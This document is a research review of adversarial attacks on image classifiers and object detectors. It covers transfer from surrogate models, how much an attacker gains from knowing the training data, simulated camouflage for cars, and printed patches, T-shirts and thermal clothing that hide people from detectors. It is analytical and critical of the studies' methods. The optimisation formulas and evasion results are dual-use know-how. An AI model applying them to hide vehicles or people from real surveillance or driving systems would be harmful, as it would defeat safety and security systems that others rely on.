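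When the attacker had the wrong architecture, computing a pattern often gave no advantage over a simple distortion. Across all eight cases, simple distortions beat computed attacks in 79 of 336 comparisons for bicycles and motorbikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women, most often when the architectures differed. The black square was the most effective simple distortion, but it also altered the picture most.

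The effect of the image source was small and uneven. The researchers tested it on the most unbalanced training sets by comparing Bing surrogates attacking Google targets with Google surrogates attacking Bing targets. For men and women, the attacks on Google targets did better, perhaps because those targets were also less accurate on ordinary pictures. The surrogate and target used different sources in both cases, so this comparison can't show how much success an attacker loses by not having images from the target's source.

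The statistics are also odd. The significant difference the researchers report (p = 0.01) is for cats and dogs, where they describe the two success-rate curves as almost overlapping, rather than for men and women, where they describe the curves as partly different. A large number of tests could explain this, since it can make a tiny difference significant, but so could a mix-up between the two tasks.

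Two web searches for "cat" probably return similar pictures, and the researchers cleaned both sets by the same rules. The difference is much larger for an attacker who has roadside photographs and faces a detector trained on aerial ones. The small effect of the image source in this study is therefore weak evidence that training data matter little in general.

### Rare targets and decoys

Imbalance in the target's training data made the rarer class easier to disguise but harder to imitate. When only 20% of the target's training pictures showed that class, attacks that disguised one of its members always worked, whatever the class balance in the surrogate's data. Making a member of the common class pass for the rare one was extremely difficult and took a larger change to the picture.

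A classifier learns to favour the common class, and the two-feature detector gives a rough estimate of this effect. With equal numbers of trucks and background patches, its threshold is 0, so the attacker must lower the average truck's score by 10 to hide it, or raise the average background's by 10 to cause a false alarm. If trucks make up 20% of the examples, the best threshold rises to ln(80/20), or about 1.4. The attacker then has to lower the average truck's score by 8.6 or raise the average background's by 11.4. This shift is modest, but Alecci and colleagues found a large difference, probably also because their networks had fewer pictures of the rare class and so learned less about it.

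If object detectors behave the same way, an unusual vehicle with few training examples would be easier to hide than a common one, and the attacker wouldn't need to know the exact class proportions in the training data. Computed patterns meant to make something else look like the unusual vehicle would work badly. The detector should recognize a faithful replica as often as the real vehicle, though it might miss both.

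The effect may be weaker in practice. Builders who know that a class is rare often compensate by repeating its pictures or adding synthetic ones. A detector also chooses among many classes and background, so it still draws a box around a rare truck that it mislabels as a common one, whereas in a two-class task every error counts as a complete success for the attacker.

### Classifiers that recognise generated pictures

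*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) separates knowledge of the data from knowledge of the method more cleanly. It attacks classifiers that tell photographs from pictures made by diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. These classifiers pass a picture through part or all of a diffusion model and measure how closely the model reproduces it, since the model tends to reproduce generated pictures more accurately than photographs.

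The researchers prepared three such methods, DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, for each of four image generators, which gave twelve classifiers. With full access to a classifier, they could bring its accuracy close to 0% by changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then made attacks on one classifier, the surrogate, and tried them on another, the target. In one set of tests, the surrogate used the target's method but had learned from a different generator's pictures. In another, it had learned from the same pictures but used a different method. Both kinds of attack transferred in nearly all cases.

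When the method differed and the generator could differ too, average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%, about what guessing would give. This happened because the targets had started putting every picture in one class, and half the test pictures belonged to it. The accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether an attacker who knows nothing about the target can make generated pictures pass as photographs. All of them pass if that class is "real", and none do if it is "generated".

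Jiang and colleagues gave the classifiers images of pure noise to see which class each one defaults to. DIRE, when trained on pictures from the ADM generator, labelled all the noise images as generated, while AEROBLADE labelled them all as real. An attacker without knowledge of the target wouldn't know which label to expect.

The data in this study also differed less than the description suggests. The researchers trained every classifier on real photographs from ImageNet and took the prompts for the generated pictures from ImageNet's labels, so those pictures showed the same kinds of objects and only the generator changed. AEROBLADE learns almost nothing from training data, since it needs only a threshold for the error. The results show that the attacker didn't need to know the exact generator, but the study didn't test an attacker who had only unrelated pictures.

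### Separate shares of one data set

Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, tested targets that average the outputs of several networks. In an ordinary version, every network trained on all of CIFAR-10. In another, each network trained on its own separate share of the images, and the researchers tuned its training settings, such as the learning rate, to that share.

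| Networks combined | Correct under attack, all data | Correct under attack, separate shares | Correct on ordinary pictures, all data | Correct on ordinary pictures, separate shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 60% | 88% | 87% |
| 5 | 35% | 70% | 94% | 84% |
| 7 | 37% | 74% | 94% | 81% |

The targets with separate shares resisted the attacks about twice as well but lost some ordinary accuracy. Andreina and colleagues attribute most of the gain in resistance to the tuning, but the tuning and the data changed together, so the effects can't be separated in their design. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, separate tuning made no significant difference, probably because the ordinary combinations already resisted the attacks well over 90% of the time.

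Andreina and colleagues also gave the networks uneven shares of each class, which made no significant difference to resistance. Mixing architectures made no significant difference either, although architecture was the attacker's biggest obstacle in the DUMB study. The results may differ because Andreina and colleagues used attacks that combine several surrogates. Such attacks are less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one architecture.

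For some of these targets, the average cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's was only 0.02 to 0.03, so the gradients were within two degrees of a right angle. In the two-feature detector, an attack fails once the angle passes 42 degrees, but 27% to 34% of the attacks on these targets succeeded. Large gradients in the targets could explain this, because they would let an attack succeed even if the two gradients were only slightly aligned.

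### The same data with a different random start

Even an attacker with the exact training data doesn't know the target's random starting weights. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tested how much this matters. They trained a surrogate and 100 targets with the same data, architecture and training method, so that only the starting weights differed. They made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 MNIST digits. On average, a version that fooled the surrogate fooled only 8% of the targets. In a similar test with 100 pictures from CIFAR-10, the figure was 36%.

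These averages probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because the researchers used a search method whose examples only just fooled the surrogate. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, enlarged changes transferred far more often than the smallest ones.

An attacker's more serious problem is predicting which examples will work. Katzir and Elovici made matching sets of CIFAR-10 examples on two surrogates that differed only in their random initialization. Matching examples had the same result against a target 80% of the time, but mostly because both failed. Among examples that fooled at least one target, agreement fell to 27%. So a trial on one surrogate is a poor guide to whether a particular pattern will fool a particular target.

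In another test, the attacker knew the data but not the algorithm. The researchers took the adversarial digits made with their neural network and tried them on random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees. The attack succeeded 74% of the time, up from 8% against the earlier targets, even though random forests are a different kind of model. A target's vulnerability sometimes matters more than the attacker's knowledge of it.

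Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer poses little threat in practice, because an attacker who must succeed won't rely on it. Their example is someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low. This is a good argument about an attacker with only one attempt, but it applies less to someone who paints a hundred trucks and would be content if a detector missed a third of them.

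None of these experiments used an object detector. Di and colleagues' Peugeot test did, but all its detectors were trained on COCO, so it can't show how much knowing the training data helps an attacker. To measure that for camouflage, researchers would have to keep the architecture fixed, train surrogates on images that differ more and more from the target's training data, and test the resulting patterns on the same painted object. They would also need to train each surrogate from several random initializations, because results from a single pair of models could be misleading.

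### Estimating the training data

Many developers train their detectors on public datasets such as COCO or ImageNet. If they name the dataset, an attacker can download the same images. If they don't, the detector's list of classes may reveal which one they used.

A developer who keeps a detector's training images secret may still have fine-tuned a public model on them, as Alecci and colleagues probably did, because training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data. Some features the public model learned from its original training data are likely to survive fine-tuning. An attacker who starts a surrogate from the same public weights gets those features without seeing the secret images, and probably matches the detector's architecture as well.

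An attacker can also watch the data being collected. Camera cars and survey drones work in the open, so anyone who sees them learns which roads they cover, from what height and in what season. This may also reveal gaps in the data. If every flight took place in summer, the builder's own pictures contain no snow, although public or synthetic pictures in the training set might.

Membership inference is a more technical method that tries to determine whether a particular picture was in the training set. A model is usually more accurate and more confident on pictures it was trained on, so an attacker can submit a picture and check whether the output is unusually accurate or confident. The method works better when the model has memorised its training examples and when it returns confidence scores as well as labels.

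A network's predicted labels alone may reveal very little about which images it was trained on. One of Szegedy and colleagues' digit networks made no errors on the half of MNIST it was trained on and misread 2.4% of the other half. If an attacker guessed that every correctly read digit was in the training set and every misread one was not, he would be right about all the training images but only 2.4% of the others. In a test with equal numbers from both halves, that is 51.2% overall, compared with 50% for random guessing. Szegedy and colleagues didn't run such a test, and confidence scores might have worked better, but a network that performs almost equally well on old and new images gives an attacker little information for telling them apart.

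Membership inference also requires candidate pictures, and it tests each one separately. To learn that a detector has seen few white trucks, an attacker would need many pictures of white trucks that might have been in the training set. He would also need query access, and with enough queries he could instead train a substitute model, as Papernot and colleagues did, without learning what the training data were.

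## Computer-simulated camouflage for whole vehicles

Repainting a real car thousands of times to find a pattern that works from every side is impractical, so researchers search for one in simulation, usually with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. The attacker needs a 3D model of the car and a surrogate detector. Most of these methods don't use the detector's training photographs, so any knowledge the attacker has of the training data affects the pattern only through the surrogate's weights.

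### How a program finds the pattern

The 3D model is a mesh of small flat faces. Its paint is a flat picture, called the texture, which wraps around the mesh so that each point on the bodywork takes its colour from one point in the texture. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed a texture for an Audi E-Tron using 20,000 simulated images from many angles and distances. Their surrogate was YOLOv3, an older detector in the YOLO family.

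Suppose the camera in one of these images is 10 metres from the car's left front corner. The renderer works out which texture point each pixel shows, draws the car and pastes it onto a street scene. The detector reports a car with a confidence of 0.9. The program then computes the gradient of that score with respect to each pixel, traces it back to the matching texture point and changes that point's colour slightly to lower the score. It repeats this thousands of times, using a different camera position each round.

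The published methods differ in detail, but most of them change the texture T to minimise something like

E_c [ L( D( M·R(T, c) + (1 − M)·B ) ) ] + β·S(T) + γ·P(T)

Here c is one viewing condition (a camera angle, a distance and a type of light), and E_c is the average over viewing conditions. R(T, c) is the rendered car, B is the background picture, and M is a mask that is 1 on the car's pixels and 0 elsewhere, so the expression inside D is the car pasted onto the background. D is the surrogate detector, and L is a loss that is large when D detects the car with high confidence. S(T) measures how rough the pattern is, P(T) measures how far its colours are from a permitted set, and β and γ weight these two penalties. Some methods omit one or both penalties.

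*ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) calculates the loss L from the highest score s, for any class, among the candidate boxes that overlap the car closely enough. The loss is −ln(1 − s), which reverses the detector's own objectness loss so that a higher score gives a higher loss. Most earlier methods lowered only the score for "car", which could leave the box in place with the label "truck".

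Averaging over viewing conditions is called expectation over transformation. Without it, the program would find a pattern that works in one picture and fails when the camera moves a metre. The program can't average over every possible condition, so it draws a few at random in each round. Suryanto and colleagues also vary the brightness, contrast and scale of the finished image to cover some changes the renderer leaves out.

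#### Penalties for rough patterns and unprintable colours

The roughness penalty compares each texture point with its neighbours. In *ACTIVE*, a difference d between two neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds −ln(1 − d) to the penalty. A sudden jump of 0.8 adds 1.61, while eight steps of 0.1 add 0.84 altogether, so gradual changes get a lower penalty. Smooth patterns also work better because a distant camera blurs fine specks into an even colour. When Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the penalty from their method in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, its success in simulation against convolutional detectors they hadn't used in the design fell from 82% to 68%.

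The colour penalty began as a printability score, which measures how far each texture colour is from the nearest colour a printer can reproduce. If the printer had only two greys, 0.2 and 0.7, a texture point of 0.6 would be 0.1 from the nearest grey and a white point (1.0) would be 0.3 from it, so the white point would receive a larger penalty. Suryanto and colleagues kept this calculation but replaced the printer's colours with the most common colours in the background scenes. This makes the car less conspicuous to people, but the penalty no longer measures how printable the pattern is.

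### From CAMOU to ACTIVE

Game engines draw realistic cars, but an attacker can't compute gradients through them. According to Suryanto and colleagues, an early method called CAMOU instead trained a second network to imitate the renderer and detector together and followed that network's gradients, but the approximation weakened the attack. FCA used a differentiable renderer, which allows exact gradients, but the renderer was old and left out shadows and reflections.

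DTA, by some of the same researchers as *ACTIVE*, trained a network to imitate a realistic renderer and repeated one small pattern across the car. Its simple projection distorted the pattern on curved panels, and the result looked like a coloured mosaic. *ACTIVE* projects the pattern from three directions and blends the projections according to which way each surface faces. The pattern no longer depends on one car's texture map, so the researchers could optimise it on five types of car and test it on five others.

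They also moved each texture from its original renderer into Unreal Engine. With FCA's texture on an Audi E-Tron, YOLOv3's AP50 was 52% in FCA's own renderer but 92% in Unreal, where the car in normal paint scored nearly 100%. With DTA's texture, AP50 rose from 17% to 42%, and with *ACTIVE*'s from 1% to 7%. The researchers who ran this comparison had a competing method of their own, but DTA, which also came from their group, became much less effective too. A camouflage can evidently exploit a renderer's flaws as well as a detector's weaknesses.

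### Distant cars and conflicting views

By 2025 the renderers had improved, and Liang and colleagues looked at the optimisation itself. They found two problems with averaging over many views.

A car 15 metres away covers about a ninth as many pixels as it does at 5 metres. Each optimization round changes only the texture points that appear in a pixel, so a distant view changes scattered specks and leaves the texture between them unchanged. Liang and colleagues copy each point's gradient to nearby points that received none, which turns the specks into continuous areas.

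The other problem is that different views can require opposing changes to the same paint. Suppose a texture has just two colours to adjust. The most difficult view, where the detector is still most confident, requires a change of (2, 0), and an easier view requires (−1, 1). The plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which is only a quarter of the change the difficult view requires in the first colour. Liang and colleagues process the difficult view first, then remove the part of the easier view's gradient that lies along the difficult view's gradient, which leaves (0, 1). The average becomes (1, 0.5). This doubles the change in the first colour to half of what the difficult view requires, though in this example the camouflage becomes slightly less effective from the easier view.

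The AP50 of YOLOv3 on the camouflaged car was 11.8% without these fixes and 2.2% with both. On Faster R-CNN, which the attacker did not use to design the texture, AP50 fell from 41.0% to 14.6%. This gain came entirely from a better calculation on the same surrogate, since the attacker learned nothing new about Faster R-CNN or its training data.

Liang and colleagues tested the finished texture on five detectors besides the surrogate. DETR and PVT use transformers.

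| Detector | Role in the experiment | AP50, normal paint | AP50, camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | surrogate | 90.2% | 2.2% |
| YOLOX | target only | 95.3% | 22.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | target only | 95.7% | 14.6% |
| Mask R-CNN | target only | 97.7% | 28.1% |
| DETR | target only | 97.6% | 6.3% |
| PVT | target only | 90.4% | 28.3% |

These are large drops, but the transfer test probably covered only one distance and one kind of light, because its YOLOv3 figures are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for 10 metres at sunset. The average gains of 13.46% and 11.03% in "attack success rate" given in the abstract are differences in AP50 from RAUCA, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, so they don't measure the additional share of cars that the detector missed.

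The camouflage worked least well at ground level, where YOLOv3's AP50 was 12.5%. At elevations of 15 degrees and above, AP50 was zero. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the tyres, which the pattern doesn't cover and which a camera sees best from the side. The training data may also have helped the camouflage at steep angles. For cars in normal paint, YOLOv3's AP50 stayed above 95% up to an elevation of 30 degrees but was only 45% at 60 degrees, probably because the everyday photographs in COCO rarely show cars from so far above. The detector already missed many cars at that angle, so the camouflage had fewer detections to prevent.

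### Changing light and the worst angles

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made 3D model with one built from photographs. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many soft-edged ellipsoids and adjusts them until their rendering matches the photographs from every side. The result looks more realistic than a mesh in a simulator.

But the ordinary version records highlights and shadows as part of the colour, so the stored colours change with the viewing direction. The optimisation can therefore give the same door one pattern seen from the left and another seen from the right, which no paint can do. R-PGA stores the surface's own colour separately from the light falling on it, and changes only the colour. The program can then place the car under a different sky and recompute its appearance. A separate image model adjusts the background to match.

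Lou and colleagues also object to the average in expectation over transformation, because a low average can hide a view from which the texture fails. Suppose a car has four equally common views, and the detector reports it when confidence is above 0.25. Texture A lowers the confidence to 0.02 from three views but leaves it at 0.70 from the fourth. Texture B lowers it to 0.20 from all four. If the loss is simply the confidence, the program would keep A, because its average is 0.19 and B's is 0.20. But the detector would still report the car from the fourth view with A, while B would prevent detection from all four.

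R-PGA keeps a running difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and light, and samples the difficult ones more often. With texture A in this example, it would use the fourth view about 40% of the time instead of 25%. The researchers show that this amounts to minimising ln Σ exp(loss) instead of the average loss. That quantity is 1.62 for A and 1.59 for B, so B is now the better texture.

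AP50 on the camouflaged car averaged 6.8% across six detectors with the full method. The average rose to 9.7% without the extra attention to difficult views, to 10.7% without the adjusted backgrounds, and to 12.6% without the separation of paint and light. More realistic light therefore contributed the most, but the attack still succeeded when any one of the three was removed.

#### Results that change with the test

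R-PGA reduced YOLOv3's AP50 from 53% to 2% and PVT's from 73% to 25%. YOLOv3 scored only 53% on the car in normal paint, compared with 90% in Liang and colleagues' transfer test, because Lou and colleagues included darkness, fog, distances up to 20 metres and views from directly overhead.

These choices can greatly change a result. FCA's texture lowered YOLOv3's AP50 by 7 points in Suryanto and colleagues' test, 38 in Liang and colleagues' and 3 in Lou and colleagues', although all three tests used CARLA. Liang and colleagues' own camouflage left an AP50 of 2% in their main tests. In Lou and colleagues' comparison it left about 12%, or 15% in another table of the same paper, even though that test was harder for the detector. An AP50 close to zero therefore means little without the figure for normal paint under the same conditions, and numbers from different papers can't be used to rank camouflages.

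Simulated figures are also a poor forecast for full-sized vehicles, as the small loss of confidence on Di and colleagues' wrapped Peugeot suggests.

### Cars that look like their surroundings

The patterns described so far would be conspicuous on a street. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* treats camouflage as a way of editing real photographs. A diffusion model repaints the vehicle in the style of a reference, either its immediate surroundings or something common in that kind of scene, so that a boat looks like water or a parked car looks like trees. Separate loss terms preserve the vehicle's shape and match its colours to the reference. The researchers train the editing model in two stages and use a detector only in the second.

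With styles taken from the surroundings, the new method cut AP50 on COCO photographs from 85.6% to 15.0% for Faster R-CNN and from 91.4% to 19.2% for ViTDet, a transformer-based detector. People judging which of three methods best matched the reference style chose the new one 53% of the time for styles taken from the surroundings and 85% of the time for styles taken from the scene in general.

The first stage is more informative about the attacker's knowledge because it uses no detector. Restyling alone reduced Faster R-CNN's AP50 on COCO from 85.6% to 67.2%. The effect varied much more on LINZ, a set of aerial photographs from New Zealand. Restyling cars to match their surroundings lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 only from 98.3% to 92.4%, but restyling them after houses, fields, trees and grass lowered ViTDet's from 97.8% to 52.9%. Across all eight combinations of detector, data set and style,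 restyling alone produced 7% to 52% of the full method's drop in AP50, mostly 15% to 30%.

An attacker with no surrogate can therefore hide some cars by making them look like something else, but most of the effect came from the detector's gradients. The attacker in this experiment also knew something about the data, because the editing model had learned from training pictures in the same data set.

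The method edits one photograph at a time and doesn't model the vehicle's geometry, so it produces a new pattern for each picture instead of a paint scheme that fits together from all sides, which was the purpose of the 3D approach. To test whether the camouflage still worked in other places, the researchers pasted pairs of vehicles into five new backgrounds for each type of scene. AP50 fell from 99.5% with normal paint to 38.2% with camouflage. The vehicle's appearance and angle to the camera stayed the same in every picture, so the test covered a change of place but not of viewpoint.

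### Designing against several detectors at once

A pattern designed on one surrogate may exploit quirks of that network alone, like the examples Nakkiran built on purpose. One remedy is to add up the losses of several surrogates, so that the program keeps only changes that help against the whole group. TACO did this with several YOLO models. However, the surrogates' gradients can cancel each other, just as gradients from different views can. When Liu and colleagues gave TACO surrogates of more varied designs, its patterns transferred worse than those from a method with a single surrogate.

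Liu and colleagues choose their surrogates by measuring the cosine between the models' gradients. They start with the two models whose gradients are least alike, then repeatedly add the model least similar to those already chosen. The four they chose were YOLOv3, ViTDet and two detectors built on ConvNeXt and Swin-T. Their method also divides the texture into small squares and resolves conflicts between gradients within each square, because the gradients may align on the roof but conflict on the doors. Resolving conflicts across the whole texture at once reduced success on unseen convolutional detectors from 82% to 71%.

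The researchers trained the pattern at 60 places in CARLA and tested it at 20 others. It succeeded in 77% of images on the four surrogates, 82% on unseen convolutional detectors and 80% on unseen transformers. The surrogate rate is probably lower because they chose the least similar models as surrogates and some of these were unusually hard to fool, since patterns are unlikely to work better in general on models the attacker doesn't have. They also counted any confidence below 50% as a success, which is twice the threshold in Di and colleagues' test.

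The choice of surrogates mattered as much as their number. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which have very similar designs, made a much worse pair than two dissimilar detectors. Success rose as the number of surrogates increased from two to four, but a fifth added almost nothing because its gradients resembled those already in the group. With only one surrogate, a pattern made on Swin-T, a transformer, did better against convolutional detectors than one made on YOLOv3, which is itself convolutional. Swin-T's gradients were closer to those of the targets. This fits Demontis and colleagues' account of transfer and suggests an attacker can't judge a surrogate by its architecture alone.

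Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, make a flat patch rather than camouflage for a whole vehicle, but their experiment shows more clearly what the attacker loses by not having the target detector. Their method, AdvAD, normally optimises the patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They also tried the other combinations of three detectors, so we can compare each detector's results when it was left out and when it was included. Results are mean average precision over all object classes on COCO photographs.

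| Detector | Plain white patch | Patch made on the other two detectors | Patch made on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.8% | 28.2% | 22.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.6% | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| SSD | 52.1% | 32.1% | 30.7% |

Including the target detector lowered its precision by only another 1 to 5 points, so most of the effect came from weaknesses the three detectors share.

The experiment shows less clearly how much a second surrogate adds. An earlier patch made on YOLOv5 alone left SSD with a precision of 37.5%, while AdvAD's patch left it with 32.1%, but the two methods also differ in their losses and in how they vary the images. AdvAD adjusts the weight of each surrogate during optimisation, which the researchers present as one of their main contributions, but removing this adjustment changed the results by less than half a point.

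### What "black-box" means in these tests

All the papers in this section that report transfer call their targets black-box, but in Liang and colleagues' experiment every detector in the table, including the surrogate, was trained on COCO. Their result therefore shows that the attack transfers across architectures, but not that it transfers across training data. It transferred much better than the attacks in the DUMB study, where most computed attacks failed once the architecture changed. This may be because camouflage can change the paint by any amount.

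The same limitation applies to Lou and colleagues' main comparison, in which all six detectors were also trained on COCO. Liu and colleagues group their unseen detectors by architecture, as convolutional networks or transformers, but not by training data. Public versions of these detectors mostly come with weights trained on COCO, so the surrogates and targets probably learned from the same photographs.

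AdvAD's claim to transfer across data sets refers to the photographs used to test the patch. The researchers optimised the patch on photographs from INRIA and tested it on photographs from COCO and another public collection, Pascal VOC. This shows that the patch works in scenes it wasn't designed for, which is useful to an attacker, but changing the test photographs doesn't change the target detector's training data.

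The image-editing study is the only one here that uses two very different kinds of photograph, but it compares surrogate and target detectors only within each kind. Pictures edited to fool Faster R-CNN reduced ViTDet's AP50 from 91.4% to 40.0% on COCO and from 97.8% to 33.7% on LINZ. The detectors' near-perfect scores on unaltered aerial pictures suggest that they were trained on aerial photographs, probably from LINZ itself.

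One result hints at how a larger difference in training data might affect the attack. Lou and colleagues also tried R-PGA's camouflage on DINO and GLIP, which they call vision foundation models. GLIP was designed to learn from large collections of images paired with text as well as from labelled boxes. The camouflage lowered AP50 from 94% to 67% for GLIP and from 90% to 74% for DINO, while all six COCO detectors fell to 26% or lower. Lou and colleagues write that the camouflage effectively compromises even these systems, but this overstates the result, because both models still found the car in most images. Different training data could explain why the attack was so much weaker on them, but so could the models' size and design, because the experiment varied all three together.

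## Trials with printed patterns, clothing, model cars and a real car

A simulated car has exactly the colours the program sets, but on a real car ink shifts the colours, sunlight adds highlights, and the camera blurs distant objects. Researchers have printed patterns on cardboard, cloth and film and photographed them to find out how much of their effect survives. Early printed attacks on detectors targeted stop signs, which all look much the same. Attacks that hide people, who vary far more in appearance, followed in 2019.

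### From a cardboard square to a T-shirt

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of the body. Their target was YOLOv2, an early detector in the YOLO family, with weights trained on COCO. They pasted the patch onto photographs of pedestrians and adjusted its pixels to lower the detector's scores, trying three versions of the loss. This is how many people YOLOv2 still found in test photographs at a threshold of 0.4:

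| Patch pasted onto the person | People still found |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Designed to lower the "person" score | 78% |
| Designed to lower the "person" score times objectness | 39% |
| Designed to lower objectness | 26% |

The first figure is 100% because the researchers treated the detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs as the correct answers. Random noise hid 13% of people and the best patch hid 74%, so optimising the patch accounts for about 61 percentage points.

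The researchers also printed the patch and filmed people holding it, but they give no figures for that test. They report that it generally worked well, but that people had to hold it in the right place. During the optimisation, the patch had always been in the middle of the person's box.

One of the patches designed to lower the "person" score came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 classified it as one, which is a class in COCO. Thys and colleagues point out that such a patch should transfer less well to a detector whose training data lack that class, and that a patch that lowers objectness avoids this problem. They also suggest that an attacker with footage from the place under surveillance could optimise a patch for that scene. The attacker wouldn't have to label the footage, since the detector supplies the bounding boxes. They did not test the difference in transfer or the scene-specific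 patch.

Cloth is harder to work with than cardboard because it wrinkles as the wearer moves. For *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues first filmed people in T-shirts printed with a checkerboard. They tracked the checkerboard's corners from frame to frame to measure how the cloth bent, and bent the adversarial pattern in the same way while optimising it. They then printed the pattern on a T-shirt and filmed 24 new videos of two or three people walking, one of them in the shirt. A frame counted as a success only if the detector, at a threshold of 0.7, missed the wearer and still found the person in ordinary clothes.

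| Method | Target | Success, pattern pasted into video | Success, printed shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' patch | YOLOv2 | 24% | 18% |
| T-shirt without the wrinkle model | YOLOv2 | 48% | 37% |
| T-shirt with the wrinkle model | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| Thys and colleagues' patch | Faster R-CNN | 22% | 14% |
| T-shirt without the wrinkle model | Faster R-CNN | 34% | 26% |
| T-shirt with the wrinkle model | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |

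In five of the six rows, the printed shirt kept about three quarters of the digital success rate. The loss may have been so small partly because the digital test used real video of people in T-shirts, so it already resembled the physical test.

Success rates varied a good deal around the average. Against YOLOv2, the best shirt succeeded in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors, and in 59% of frames with people and places that the researchers hadn't used in the design. It worked well up to about 4 metres away and 20 degrees from straight ahead. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, which hid part of the shirt, success fell to 32%.

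YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN were both trained on COCO, but a pattern optimised against one fooled the other only 10% to 13% of the time, even in the digital test. A surrogate with the right training data was therefore of little use to this attacker. Xu and colleagues had to optimise a pattern against both detectors at once to fool YOLOv2 53% of the time and Faster R-CNN 47% of the time, again in the digital test.

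Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, studied transfer more systematically, across data sets and kinds of object as well as detectors. They tested their patterns on posters and clothes, and in one demonstration a pattern optimised on COCO photographs evaded YOLOv2.

### Clothes that work from every side

A patch on the chest has no effect when the camera is behind the wearer. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) designed a pattern that repeats across a whole length of cloth, so that a tailor can cut it into any shape. They had it made into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Later designs use a 3D model of a dressed person, much as vehicle camouflage uses a 3D model of a car.

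Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, used such a model to design a shirt and trousers against Faster R-CNN. In simulation, the detector's AP50 was 89% for people wearing a random pattern and 0.03% for people wearing the adversarial one. Two people then wore the real clothes and turned on the spot in front of a camera. Faster R-CNN, at a threshold of 0.5, failed to detect the wearer in 96% of the frames.

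The pattern worked almost as well in reality as in simulation, but the conditions suited the attacker. The pattern covered most of the body, the main test took place at 4 metres, and the target was the detector the researchers had used to design it. They had also shifted the pattern at random during optimisation so that small tailoring errors wouldn't ruin it. They give no figure for ordinary or random clothes in the physical test.

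The simulation did not predict physical results well when a filter cleaned up the image before detection. One filter, which tones down abrupt changes of colour, hardly helped in simulation, leaving an AP50 of 0.87%, but with real clothes of the same design the attack success rate was only 28%. Physical and digital results did agree for many of the other combinations tested, and Zhang and colleagues describe the two sets as mostly consistent.

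*AdvTiles* (2026), a more recent design, builds the pattern from small optimised tiles. In its physical test, the clothes had a success rate above 90% from most directions around the wearer. Ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect, so a busy pattern alone wasn't enough to hide a person.

### Clothing for thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that people and objects give off, so an attacker must create a pattern of apparent warmth instead of colour. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothing with such patterns, designed against YOLOv9. The same volunteers stood in the same positions wearing adversarial, random-pattern and ordinary clothing.

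| Clothing | Attack success, indoors | Attack success, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern | 80.11% | 76.85% |
| Random pattern | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |

This is one of the more informative physical trials because it also tested clothing with a random pattern. YOLOv9 missed the wearer 15 to 19 points more often in the random pattern than in ordinary clothes, and another 54 points more often in the optimised one. About a quarter of the effect or less therefore came from looking unusual, and the rest came from optimising the pattern against the detector. However, the researchers compared viewing angles at a threshold of 0.7, which is high enough to make a person easier to hide.

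Adding a second sensor doesn't necessarily defeat such clothing. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), five volunteers, in groups of two to four, wore clothes with both a visible and a thermal pattern. The researchers report that the clothes evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal images in different ways. They compared the clothes with ordinary clothes, random patterns and a hand-held patch, but not with two earlier methods, because they couldn't get the special materials needed.

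### Model cars and projected aerial photographs

Researchers usually test vehicle camouflage by printing it on a model car. Liang and colleagues used Audis at 1:24 scale, and Liu and colleagues used a 1:18 model, photographed from different angles and distances. In Liu and colleagues' test, the attack's success rate fell from 77% in simulation to 66% on the model against the four surrogate detectors, from 82% to 73% against convolutional detectors they hadn't used in the design, and from 80% to 71% against transformers. They attribute most of the decline to differences between the CARLA scenes and the places where they took the photographs.

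A trial with a model car uses real ink, a real lens and real light. At half a metre from the camera, a 1:18 model fills as much of the picture as a full-sized car at 9 metres. But the light from the model passes through only half a metre of air rather than 9, and the model's small panels don't reflect the sky and street as a real car's do.

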